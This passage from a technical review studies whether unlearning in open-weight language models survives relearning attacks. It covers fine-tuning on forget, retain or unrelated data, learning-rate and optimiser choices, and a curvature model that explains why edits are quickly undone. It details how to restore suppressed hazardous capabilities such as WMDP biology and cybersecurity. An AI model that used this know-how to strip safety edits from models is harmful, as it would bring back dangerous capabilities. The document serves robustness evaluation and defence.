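An attacker may not have the forgotten material. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters using Yi-6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters. The researchers applied gradient ascent for 100 successive unlearning requests on arXiv abstracts and GitHub code, which reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on one of three kinds of data, choosing the amount as a share of the forget set's size.

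| Amount of data | Forget data | Retain data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on a tenth of the forget set restored more of the lost score than training on ten times as much unrelated text. But the unrelated text still restored most of it, so keeping the forget set secret would have delayed this attack without preventing it. The methods that don't train the model (paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prefix, five demonstrations in the prompt, and compressing the weights to four bits) all left accuracy at 0.03% or less.

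Much of this recovery may come from repairing general damage to the model. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same unlearning procedure cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2% and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 39.6% to zero, so the model lost far more than the abstracts and code in the forget set. Training such a model on any ordinary text should help it predict text again, including text in the forget set. Without an oracle, the experiment can't separate this general improvement from recovery of what the forget set had taught.

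Xu and colleagues also found edits after which forget accuracy barely recovered when the attacker had no forget data. One used WAGLE, which limits changes to the most influential weights, and lowered forget accuracy to 27.8% and retain accuracy to 51.4%. Fine-tuning on unrelated data raised forget accuracy only to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The qualifier is needed because the attacks they report on these edits used only retain or unrelated data, and in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

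Retain data can restore forgotten text more effectively than forget data, and combining them can work better still. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) attacked edited models on TOFU with retain data, forget data or both, and scored how readily the models reproduced the forgotten text. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model edited by gradient ascent, the score rose from 0.086 to 0.153 with forget data, 0.284 with retain data and 0.401 with both. The score for a reference model trained only on the retained authors never rose above 0.081.

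The contrast was larger for RMU on a three-billion-parameter model. The score rose from 0.054 to 0.123 with retain data, to 0.139 with forget data, and to 0.755 with the mixture of the two. A tester who tried each kind of data only on its own would have thought the edit fairly robust.

### Learning rate, optimiser and run length

The learning rate can determine whether an attack fails or succeeds quickly. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) downloaded versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 with eight billion parameters that other researchers had edited and published. They fine-tuned every weight on 1,020 biology questions from WMDP and tested on 255 others. Each run stopped when the model passed 60% accuracy, after 510 steps, or when its perplexity on ordinary text doubled. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so a doubling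 means the model has become much worse at predicting text.

The table gives the average number of steps needed to reach 60% accuracy over three runs. If that average is the full 510 steps, the table gives the final accuracy instead.

| Model | Starting accuracy | Rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
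| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RR | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | not reached (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | not reached (49.9%) | 63 | 43 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | not reached (50.6%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | not reached (45.6%) | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | not reached (44.4%) | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
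| TAR | 29.0% | not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

SimNPO and NPO-SAM are variants of NPO. ELM trains the model to answer like someone who doesn't know the subject, while RR and RepNoise disrupt the model's internal activations on harmful text. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning. At the lowest learning rate, 510 steps raised the TAR model's accuracy by less than two points, but at $10^{-5}$ and above, it reached 60% in about 66 steps. Every other edited model needed fewer steps at the learning rate where it relearned fastest, so TAR did add some resistance, though far less than its result at the lowest rate suggests.

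The RMU model also took 510 steps to pass 60% at the lowest rate, and about 23 at the highest. The model with no unlearning took 10. These small numbers are coarse because they appear to be averages of checks made every ten steps. If so, 10 means that the model had passed 60% by the first check.

The unedited model started at 48.2%, so reaching 60% requires some improvement beyond recovering what the edits suppressed. The extra accuracy could come from practice with the format or from biology that the training and test questions share. Every row includes some of this improvement, so the first row is needed to interpret the others. At the highest rate, RMU added about 13 steps to the number an attacker would have needed without it.

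Measured resistance also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The table's results come from AdamW, a standard choice. Rosati and colleagues also attacked the ELM-edited model with three other optimisers, trying three learning rates for each. The fewest steps needed to reach 60% were 36 with Sophia, 60 with AdaHessian and 316 with Muon, compared with 20 with AdamW. A tester who used only Muon would have judged the same weights about sixteen times as resistant. Muon worked fastest at the highest learning rate they tried, so an even higher one might have narrowed the gap.

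When runs have a step limit, the step count alone doesn't distinguish between attacks that fail. The attacks on RMU and TAR both used all 510 steps at the lowest rate, but RMU's score had risen to 55.8% and was probably close to passing, while TAR's had hardly changed. Both would be recorded as "more than 510 steps", so the final score should be reported with the step count.

Averaging over repeated runs can also mislead, because an attacker would keep the model from one of the fastest runs. Gradient difference averaged 223 steps with a standard deviation of 248, and its average final accuracy was below 60%. With three runs, those numbers are consistent with one run reaching the step limit and the other two taking about 80 steps each.

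### Low scores for the wrong reason

Edited models start from different scores, but the table gives little sign that a lower starting score explains slower recovery. ELM started lowest and was among the quickest to recover, while TAR started higher than most and was the slowest.

The problem is more serious for the area under the curve when $\Phi$ is the loss, which has no upper limit. If gradient ascent drives the excess loss to 48 and a single training step removes it, that one point adds as much to Tran and Woo's sum as an excess of 1 lasting 48 steps. Using one minus the accuracy as $\Phi$ avoids this, because no single point can then add more than 1.

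A broken model can also look resistant to relearning. When Xu and colleagues raised the learning rate of gradient ascent to $3\times10^{-5}$ for 100 requests, accuracy fell to zero on both the forget and retain sets. Fine-tuning on the whole forget set then raised accuracy to only 2.1% and 1.8%, respectively. Judged by the recovery score alone, this would be one of the most successful edits in the study, but the model was unusable.

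Partial damage is easier to miss. Chen and colleagues used gradient ascent to edit a one-billion-parameter model. Before any attack, the edited model had a utility score of 0.199, compared with 0.596 for the reference model. Training it on forget data alone raised its utility only to 0.359 and recovered little of the forgotten text. Adding retain data restored utility to 0.598 and recovered much more of the text. Some of the model's apparent resistance to relearning from forget data may have come from its poor general condition, which the retain data repaired.

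Multiple-choice questions create another difficulty, because a model can recognise an answer it can't produce, or eliminate the wrong options without knowing the right one. Suslik and colleagues tested each erased concept with both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. After an edit called CRISP, Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, answered 2.1% of the open-ended questions correctly but 32.9% of the multiple-choice ones. Guessing accounts for only 25 points of the multiple-choice score.

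The two formats can rank edits in opposite orders. Adding the embedding edit to CRISP lowered Gemma's multiple-choice score from 32.9% to 29.2% but raised its open-ended score from 2.1% to 10.1%. This may be partly because Suslik and colleagues had tuned the edits for multiple choice. A relearning test in only one format can therefore lead someone who cares about the other to choose the wrong edit.

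### Reporting the cheapest recovery

Since an attacker can choose the data, learning rate and optimiser, the relevant cost is the lowest one that works. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of attacks that a tester has tried, it is

$$C(\theta')=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \text{cost}(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S_f\big(a(\theta')\big)\ge\tau,\qquad U\big(a(\theta')\big)\ge u,$$

where $U$ is utility and $u$ is the least that would leave the model worth using. The utility condition excludes attacks that restore the capability by wrecking everything else. The edited model must meet a similar condition before the attack, or the developer could win by releasing a broken model.

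Adding another attack to $\mathcal{A}$ can lower the measured amount of training needed to recover the capability but never raise it, so any published figure is an upper limit on the true amount. For TAR, that limit is about 66 steps, regardless of what happened at the lowest learning rate. Searching for a good setting adds only a little more training. Running all five learning rates for 66 steps each would take 330 steps, fewer than the single failed run at $10^{-6}$.

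If every attack fails, the tester can report the highest score reached, along with the attacks and budgets tried. Xiao and colleagues' 31.6% on cybersecurity is one such score, and a different attack might score higher.

The attack search needs to be the same for the edited model, the unedited model and, where one exists, an oracle, because attacking one model more carefully than another would bias the comparison. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, the fastest recovery took about 2.3 times as many steps for RMU as for the unedited model, and 6.6 times as many for TAR. The closest thing to an oracle was a different model pretrained on filtered data, which needed about 126 steps.

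## Why the smallest damaging edit is quick to undo

Most of the edited models that Rosati and colleagues attacked reached the threshold within a few dozen steps. A simple model of the loss around a trained network explains why an edit that does damage by changing the weights only slightly tends to be quick to undo. It also predicts which edits should last longer, and experiments on language models partly support this prediction.

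### Stiff and soft directions

Suppose training has brought the original model to a low point of the loss on the forget set, where the slope is zero. Moving the weights away from that point raises the loss, and some directions raise it much faster than others. A direction here means a change to many weights at once, in fixed proportions. Its *curvature* is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move along it. The matrix of second derivatives, the *Hessian*, collects this information, and its eigenvectors give a set of perpendicular directions that can be treated separately. If $d_i$ is the displacement along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ the curvature there, the added loss near the low point is approximately

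$$L=\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i d_i^2 .$$

Directions with high curvature are *stiff*, and those with low curvature are *soft*.

No $\lambda_i$ exceeds the largest curvature, $\lambda_{\max}$, so an edit of length $\|d\|$ adds at most $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|d\|^2$ to the loss. It adds that much only if it lies entirely along the stiffest direction. The shortest edit that adds a loss of $\Delta$ therefore lies along that direction and has length

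$$\|d\|=\sqrt{2\Delta/\lambda_{\max}} .$$

Length here means distance in weight space, not the number of weights that the edit changes.

Now let an attacker train the edited model by gradient descent. The slope along direction $i$ is $\lambda_i d_i$, so each step changes the displacement to

$$d_i-\eta\lambda_i d_i=(1-\eta\lambda_i)\,d_i .$$

In directions where the loss has high curvature, a smaller edit is enough to damage the capability, and each training step removes a larger share of that edit. The smallest damaging edit is therefore also the fastest to undo at any learning rate up to $1/\lambda_{\max}$.

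Take two directions with curvatures 100 and 1, a target of $\Delta=2$ and a learning rate of $\eta=0.005$:

| | Stiff edit | Soft edit |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature $\lambda$ | 100 | 1 |
| Length of the edit | 0.2 | 2 |
| Displacement removed per step | 50% | 0.5% |
| Steps until 1% of the added loss is left | 4 | 460 |

Both edits raise the loss by the same amount, so they look the same in a test without fine-tuning. Over four steps of a fine-tuning attack, the stiff edit's added loss falls from 2 to 0.5, 0.125, 0.031 and then 0.008, while the soft edit's falls by only about 4%.

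For small $\eta\lambda$, the number of steps is roughly $\ln(100)/(2\eta\lambda)$. Substituting $\lambda=2\Delta/\|d\|^2$ shows that, for a fixed amount of damage, the number of steps grows with the square of the edit's length. This fits Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that the methods that best resisted recovery had moved the weights furthest. But a longer edit is harder to undo only if the damage itself lies along a soft direction. Lengthening a stiff edit with a movement that doesn't affect the loss would not make it harder to undo.

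A higher learning rate helps the attacker only up to a point. At $\eta=0.01$, the stiff edit disappears in one step and the soft one in 230. Above $\eta=0.02$, any displacement along the stiff direction grows with every step and training diverges, so the stiffest direction limits how fast the attacker can train along all the others. Some defences use this limit by raising the curvature at the released model. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature is the *condition number*, here 100, and it roughly determines how much longer the soft edit lasts than the stiff one.

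### How unlearning ends up in stiff directions

Gradient ascent moves the weights towards the shortest damaging edit, even though unlearning methods aren't explicitly designed to find it. Each ascent step multiplies the displacement along direction $i$ by $1+\eta\lambda_i$, whereas a descent step multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. Suppose the original model is slightly off its low point, by 0.001 in each of the two directions. After 14 steps of gradient ascent at the same learning rate, the stiff displacement has grown to 0.29 and the added loss has passed 2. The soft displacement has grown by only 7%, to 0.00107, so nearly all of the edit lies along the stiff direction.

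The retain set doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the retain loss has the same directions as the forget loss, but with curvatures $\mu_i$ instead of $\lambda_i$. An edit along direction $i$ that adds $\Delta$ to the forget loss then adds $\Delta\mu_i/\lambda_i$ to the retain loss, so for a given $\Delta$, the loss of utility depends only on the ratio of the two curvatures. An edit along a direction with $\lambda=100$ and $\mu=1$ reduces utility as much as an edit along one with $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=0.01$, but the second edit would last far longer. If such soft directions exist, a developer can make a durable edit without losing more utility, but a method that follows the gradient will usually take the stiff direction.

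### Steps and examples

An attacker may be short of examples rather than computing time. At the start of the attack, the slope along the edit has size

$$G=\lambda\|d\|=\sqrt{2\Delta\lambda},$$

which is 20 for the stiff edit and 2 for the soft one. The attacker has to estimate it from examples whose individual gradients vary. If they vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging $n$ of them leaves an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which equals the slope itself when

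$$n=\frac{\sigma^2}{G^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\Delta\lambda}.$$

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, call the general form of this number the gradient noise scale. Their formula for many directions weights each one by its curvature, but the curvature cancels when there is only one direction. A step using a batch of this size gives half the improvement of a step using a noiseless gradient, if each uses its best learning rate. Across tasks from image recognition to game playing, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude.

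If $\sigma$ is 20 in both directions, signal matches noise after 1 example for the stiff edit and 100 for the soft one. If an attacker instead trains to convergence on one small set of examples, the minimum for that set is slightly away from the true one, which leaves an expected loss of $\sigma^2/(2\lambda n)$ along the edited direction. At the same sample sizes, this equals the 2 that the edit added, so on average the training doesn't reduce the loss. Reducing the remaining loss to 1% of what the edit added takes 100 examples for the stiff edit and 10,000 for the soft one.

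But noise is probably not equal in all directions. If its variance is proportional to curvature, $\sigma^2=c\lambda$, the curvature cancels and $n=c/(2\Delta)$ for both edits. With noise of 20 along the stiff direction and 2 along the soft one, signal matches noise after one example for either edit. The soft edit still takes 460 steps to undo, so it requires more computing than the stiff one but no more data.

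Proportional noise has some support. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves proportionality, up to constant factors, for the model of training it analyses. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes earlier measurements in which gradient variance matched curvature closely in an image-recognition network and reasonably well in a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

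Undoing the stiff edit could even take more examples than undoing the soft one. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, found that within a layer the noise variance grows as $\lambda^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 1 and 2. They found $\gamma$ close to 1 for squared-error loss and up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. The number of examples needed is then proportional to $\lambda^{\gamma-1}$, so at $\gamma=1.4$ the stiff edit in the example would need about six times as many as the soft one. These measurements come from small networks near the end of training, and $\gamma$ differed between layers. A large language model pushed away from its low point by an edit may behave differently. With small random batches, noise along stiff directions would also disturb the recovery of a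 soft edit, so undoing the soft edit may still take more examples.

### Limits of the quadratic model

The quadratic formula applies only near the original weights. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) justifies using it on the grounds that unlearning starts from a converged model, where the approximation is most accurate. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far from the original weights it holds, using language models with 60 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on computer code, measured how much the loss on the original pretraining data rose, and compared this rise with the quadratic prediction for the same change in weights.

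The prediction was usually too high. It was close when the fine-tuning used a low learning rate and became less accurate at higher rates. It was also less accurate for models with longer pretraining, in a range from 12 to 192 billion tokens, and widely used language models have trained on trillions. An unlearning edit may also raise the loss more than ordinary fine-tuning does, because it raises the forget loss on purpose, whereas fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss only as a side effect. The quadratic model is therefore a better guide to which of two edits will last longer than to how many steps it takes to undo one.

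The choice of optimiser matters too, because the calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Newton's method divides the gradient along each direction by the curvature there, so it removes the same share of every displacement and the soft edit loses its advantage. That takes too much computation for a large model, but common optimisers do something similar with less. Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. *Taming Curvature* (2026) explains that the curvature of the rescaled Hessian then governs training.

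*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that AdamW without its averaging and weight decay moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of the gradient. If the stiff and soft directions in the example were each a single weight, steps of 0.005 would bring the added loss down to 1% after 36 steps in the stiff direction and 360 in the soft one. The ratio between the step counts would fall from 115 to 10. Real directions mix many weights, so rescaling each weight separately corrects only part of the difference.

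Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, goes further. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, Muon balances high- and low-curvature directions more evenly than gradient descent does. But it was the slowest of the four optimisers that Rosati and colleagues tried on the ELM-edited model, so it isn't necessarily the better attack. Rescaling also amplifies noise along low-curvature directions. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) calculates that Newton's method does worse when this noise is large, in one case worse than plain stochastic gradient descent. An attacker who rescales to save steps may therefore need more examples.

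### Dominant and minor components

The Hessian of a model with eight billion weights has about $6\times10^{19}$ entries, so nobody can simply list its stiff directions. Xiao and colleagues looked at the model's activations instead. The two are related through the way a layer learns. A layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, and the gradient for $W$ is the product of $a$ and the gradient $g$ at the layer's output. Under a standard approximation, the curvature along a pair of directions, one for inputs and one for outputs, is

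$$\lambda_{ij}\approx\alpha_i\beta_j,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the mean square of the activations along input direction $i$, and $\beta_j$ that of the gradients along output direction $j$. Changing how a layer responds to a pattern that is strong in many texts is therefore a stiff edit, while changing its response to a rare, faint pattern is a soft one.

Xiao and colleagues recorded activations in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed the forget set. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations varied most. A few *dominant components* accounted for most of the variance, and many *minor components* accounted for the rest. They recorded the activations again after unlearning and after relearning. Gradient ascent had moved the activations mainly along the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much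 less of the movement along the minor components. The pattern was the same for NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, an edit that changes the outputs of particular blocks. It also held with LoRA and with smaller forget sets.

They derived a formula for the share of the movement along component $k$ that relearning reverses in $T$ steps:

$$\text{Recovery}_k\approx1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along the component and $c$ is a constant. In the quadratic model, the corresponding share is $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T\approx1-\exp(-\eta\lambda T)$, so variance plays the part of curvature. To take invented numbers, if $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.05 for a dominant component and a hundredth of that for a minor one, 100 steps reverse 99% of the movement along the first and 5% along the second.

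The derivation treats the network as approximately linear in its weights and assumes that the attacker's data vary along the same dominant components as the forget set. The measurements alone are also weaker evidence than they may appear, because activations already vary mostly along the dominant components. An edit that disturbed each component in proportion to its usual variation would therefore show the same concentration. Moving activations back also doesn't necessarily recover the model's answers. Stronger evidence comes from changing which components the edit uses and then testing the model on questions.

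Xiao and colleagues also argue that some of the minor components would stay hidden however long the attack ran. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance along a component that texts on the same topic have in common. With batches of $B$ examples, the signal-to-noise ratio of the relearning gradient is about $\sqrt{B\rho/(1-\rho)}$. For $B=16$, this is 4 if $\rho$ is 0.5 and 0.4 if $\rho$ is 0.01. When $\rho$ is that small, training on some facts gives little information about the minor components of others. The argument depends on $\rho$ being close to zero for minor components, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who already has the forgotten facts and trains on those.

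### Filtering the update

A developer can keep an edit away from the dominant components by removing them from the update. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) presents a method for this, which the two developed after examining what a typical update changes. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing that fact or by losing its grasp of what "capital" means. In a small Llama model, the update for unlearning this sentence was so similar to the one for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" that Sondej and Yang estimated the damage to the second fact at 84% of the damage to the first.

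CIR works on the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks that process each token separately and seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. For each block, it collects the incoming activations and outgoing gradients on the forget set. It subtracts the mean and leading principal components from each, because a pattern common to many texts is unlikely to be specific to the fact in question, then multiplies what remains to get the update. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and recomputed them after every pass through the data.

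They paired CIR with MLP Breaking, a loss that pushes each block's output on forget texts towards being perpendicular to its original output.

They argue that relearning is quick because ordinary edits damage general knowledge, which the attacker's data also contain and so repair. To test this, they ran 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack, and recorded WMDP accuracy when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. The attack never restored accuracy above that level, so it did not reverse the earlier drop, which had occurred with little disturbance to the retained text. They chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest value for which this held, so the exact figure may not carry over to other models. The requirement can still be strict, since two older methods stopped at the same limit had each lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

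Xiao and colleagues explain CIR through curvature. CIR removes the components with the largest $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$, so the edit stays in directions where the product $\lambda_{ij}$ is small and each relearning step reverses little of it. This holds only if the dominant components in the attacker's data match those that CIR removed. The two explanations are compatible, since patterns that many texts share also tend to have large variance.

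In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of small experiments. Almost every method raised the forget loss, but relearning typically reversed the increase immediately. Edits lasted longer with a filter that allowed a change to an individual weight only if it would also lower the retain loss. Sondej and Yang later found that such a filter lets some of the damage through. In the Paris example, removing whole rows and columns of the update reduced the unwanted effect on the Spanish capital from 33% to 5% of the wanted effect on a paraphrase about the French capital.

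### Changing the loss as well

Xiao and colleagues' own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), changes the loss instead of the update. Before computing the unlearning loss, it removes the mean and the leading components from the model's internal representation $h$:

$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle v_k ,$$

where $v_0$ is the direction of the mean and the other $v_k$ are the leading components. RMU or MLP Breaking then acts on what remains. The table shows the results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, again scored on facts held back from the attacker. Guessing gives 25%.

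| Method | Before relearning | After relearning | MMLU before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
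| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

On its own, MCU lowers RMU's accuracy after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%, and it reduces MMLU accuracy by 3.5 points. Added to RMU with CIR, it lowers accuracy after relearning from 50.5% to 43.3%. MCU probably does little alone because it filters only the representation used to compute the loss. The weight update still multiplies the resulting gradient by unfiltered input activations, so it changes the network's response to patterns that many texts share. CIR removes those patterns too. With MLP Breaking, most of the improvement comes from CIR, which lowers accuracy after relearning by 18.6 points, while MCU lowers it by a further 5.6.

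Because the starting scores differ, Xiao and colleagues also compared versions of the last two edits with nearly equal accuracy before the attack, 23.6% and 23.9%. After relearning, accuracy reached 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it. Suppressing the answers this far took 208 steps with MCU and 96 without it. This is consistent with the quadratic model, in which soft directions are slow to move along for the developer as well as the attacker.

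The most direct test of the theory varies only which 32 components the loss ignores. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when the loss ignored the dominant components, 36.9% when it ignored components from the middle of the ranking, and 37.6% when it ignored random directions. Ignoring the dominant components also worked best on the biology questions, by about three points. So the benefit comes from avoiding the dominant components specifically, not from restricting the edit in general.

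These differences are measured on few questions, only about 40 for cybersecurity (a fifth of 203). The score is the average probability that the model assigns to the right answer, which is less noisy than a count of correct answers, but a gap of a few points could still be partly chance. The results also depend on settings. On biology, MCU with $K=2$ left accuracy after relearning at 36.7%, worse than the 29.7% without MCU, while $K=4$ gave 24.3%. On cybersecurity, adding sharpness-aware minimisation to MLP Breaking and CIR worked better than adding MCU, at 28.5%, but it did worse on biology and historical dates.

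MCU did help on other models. When added to MLP Breaking and CIR, it lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after relearning from 41.7% to 36.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 30.3% to 24.3% for Gemma2-9B. It also limited recovery when the attacker trained the edited Llama model to reproduce the original's activations on the known facts. Accuracy on the other facts rose from 25.8% to 28.7% with MCU and from 19.1% to 35.8% without it. This attack is useful mainly as a severe test, since an attacker with the original model would not need to relearn anything.

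Some of the accuracy that remains above 25% may come from guessing the longest option rather than from surviving knowledge. Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which their own attack had raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the few other questions. Retraining on similar questions may teach a model to guess this way.

Choi and colleagues spread the edit more evenly by using an optimiser whose updates give all the main directions of a weight matrix's gradient roughly equal size. They removed a tenth of the TOFU data from a model and then retrained it on a random tenth of what it had lost. To measure recovery, they found the shortest piece of a forgotten answer from which the model could complete the rest. The model recovered less after the more even updates than after AdamW, whether the data had been removed with gradient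 difference, NPO or RMU. They suggest that this may be because their edits move the internal representations further, at least for RMU. They didn't test whether those edits lie in softer directions.

All these experiments remove facts. Filtering out common components suits facts because each fact depends on fairly rare patterns. Sondej and Yang expect it to work less well for tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking. The patterns behind a tendency may occur in a large share of texts. If so, CIR would remove from the update the components that the edit has to change.

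## Which weights an edit changes and how far it moves them

An edit can be small because it changes few weights or because it moves the weights only a short distance, and these two measures often rank edits differently. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so changing one weight by 2 moves a network a distance of 2, while changing a million weights by 0.001 each moves it a distance of 1. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues edited a one-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. Gradient ascent, which adjusts nearly every weight slightly, moved the weights a distance of 1.3, while setting 3% of the weights in the model's MLP blocks to zero moved them 111.

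The quadratic model of the loss holds only near the original weights, so it is little help with edits that delete weights. The evidence on those edits comes from experiments.

### A handful of neurons can disable a model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that cripples a language model when silenced. They added random noise to the model's input, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and silenced them in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Silencing three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000, and the model scored zero on all seven benchmarks they tried. The abstract's figure of a 20-order-of-magnitude rise comes from a smaller model, Gemma-7B.

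Across 21 models, the number of critical neurons ranged from 3 to 45. In two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues also silenced every combination of these neurons. In the one-billion-parameter model, which had four, silencing any three raised perplexity from 18 to at most 25, but silencing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Any one of the four could apparently compensate for the other three well enough to keep the model working.

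Damage from so few weights can also take little training to repair. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, setting a single weight to zero raised perplexity from 17 to 2,884. Training only that weight's matrix row for 400 steps on a laptop removed about 93% of the increase in loss. The training spread the correction over tens of entries in the row rather than simply restoring the old weight, and the direction of the correction was almost unrelated to the row's original contents.

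This repair used the original model's outputs as the training target, an advantage an attacker may not have. It also left perplexity at 25, still well above the original 17. Even so, the network recovered most of what it had lost without the deleted weight.

### Removed concepts return in other neurons

These experiments disabled whole models, whereas unlearning is meant to remove something specific. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tried to remove the concept of place names from DistilBERT, a small language model they had fine-tuned to pick out names in text. They ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, then set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its answers that are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two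 more passes through the training data, the score was back to 0.915.

After the edit, the concept had moved away from the last layer, whose share of the neurons that responded most to place names fell from 22% to 9%. Layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. The neurons that took over had often responded to related words already. One had been active on "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and after retraining it was also active on "Damascus" and "Maltese".

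This is good evidence that other neurons can take over a removed concept, but weaker evidence that remnants of the concept sped up the recovery. The retraining data were full of place names, and the original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs, so recovering in two may be no faster than learning the task afresh. Ranking neurons by their responses also doesn't reliably identify the ones that performance depends on. In DistilGPT2, another small model, removing the top-ranked half lowered the F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The model recovered fully from both within eight epochs.

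In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) selected individual weights instead of neurons. They trained a mask to select which weights in the upper half of GPT-2 to delete. The training objective favored masks that made the model uncertain about chosen facts, left its other predictions unchanged, and deleted as few weights as possible. In the smallest GPT-2, deleting 1.4% of the eligible weights raised average perplexity on the chosen facts from 162 to about 750. Perplexity on other facts and on ordinary text hardly changed.

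Searches from different random starts found sets of weights that suppressed the same facts but typically had only 3–4% of their combined weights in common. Deleting three such sets together raised perplexity on the facts by about 1,980, compared with 380 for a single set. The facts evidently don't depend on one small group of weights, so deleting any one group leaves others that further training can build on.

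Bayazit and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and looked at 363 test questions linked to the suppressed facts. When they trained only a new output layer, the edited model scored 14.4 points lower than the unedited one on these questions and 6.8 points lower on the whole test. When they trained every weight, the gap on the linked questions shrank to 3.6 points and was no longer specific to the suppressed facts, since the gap on the whole test was 5.1 points. A version of the edit that deleted whole neurons left no gap after full fine-tuning.

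### Image networks that did not recover

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) report an exception to this pattern of recovery. The "neurons" in the title are individual weights. They trained ResNet image classifiers, ranked all the weights by absolute size, set one tenth of the ranking to zero, and retrained the remaining weights for 20 epochs. The networks recovered from losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights. Without those weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. By deleting smaller groups within that tenth, they traced the lasting damage to a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights.

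The result doesn't give developers a way to permanently remove a capability. The deleted weights were held at zero throughout retraining, and an attacker who downloaded the model would have no reason to do that. The damage also affected the entire task rather than a chosen part of it.

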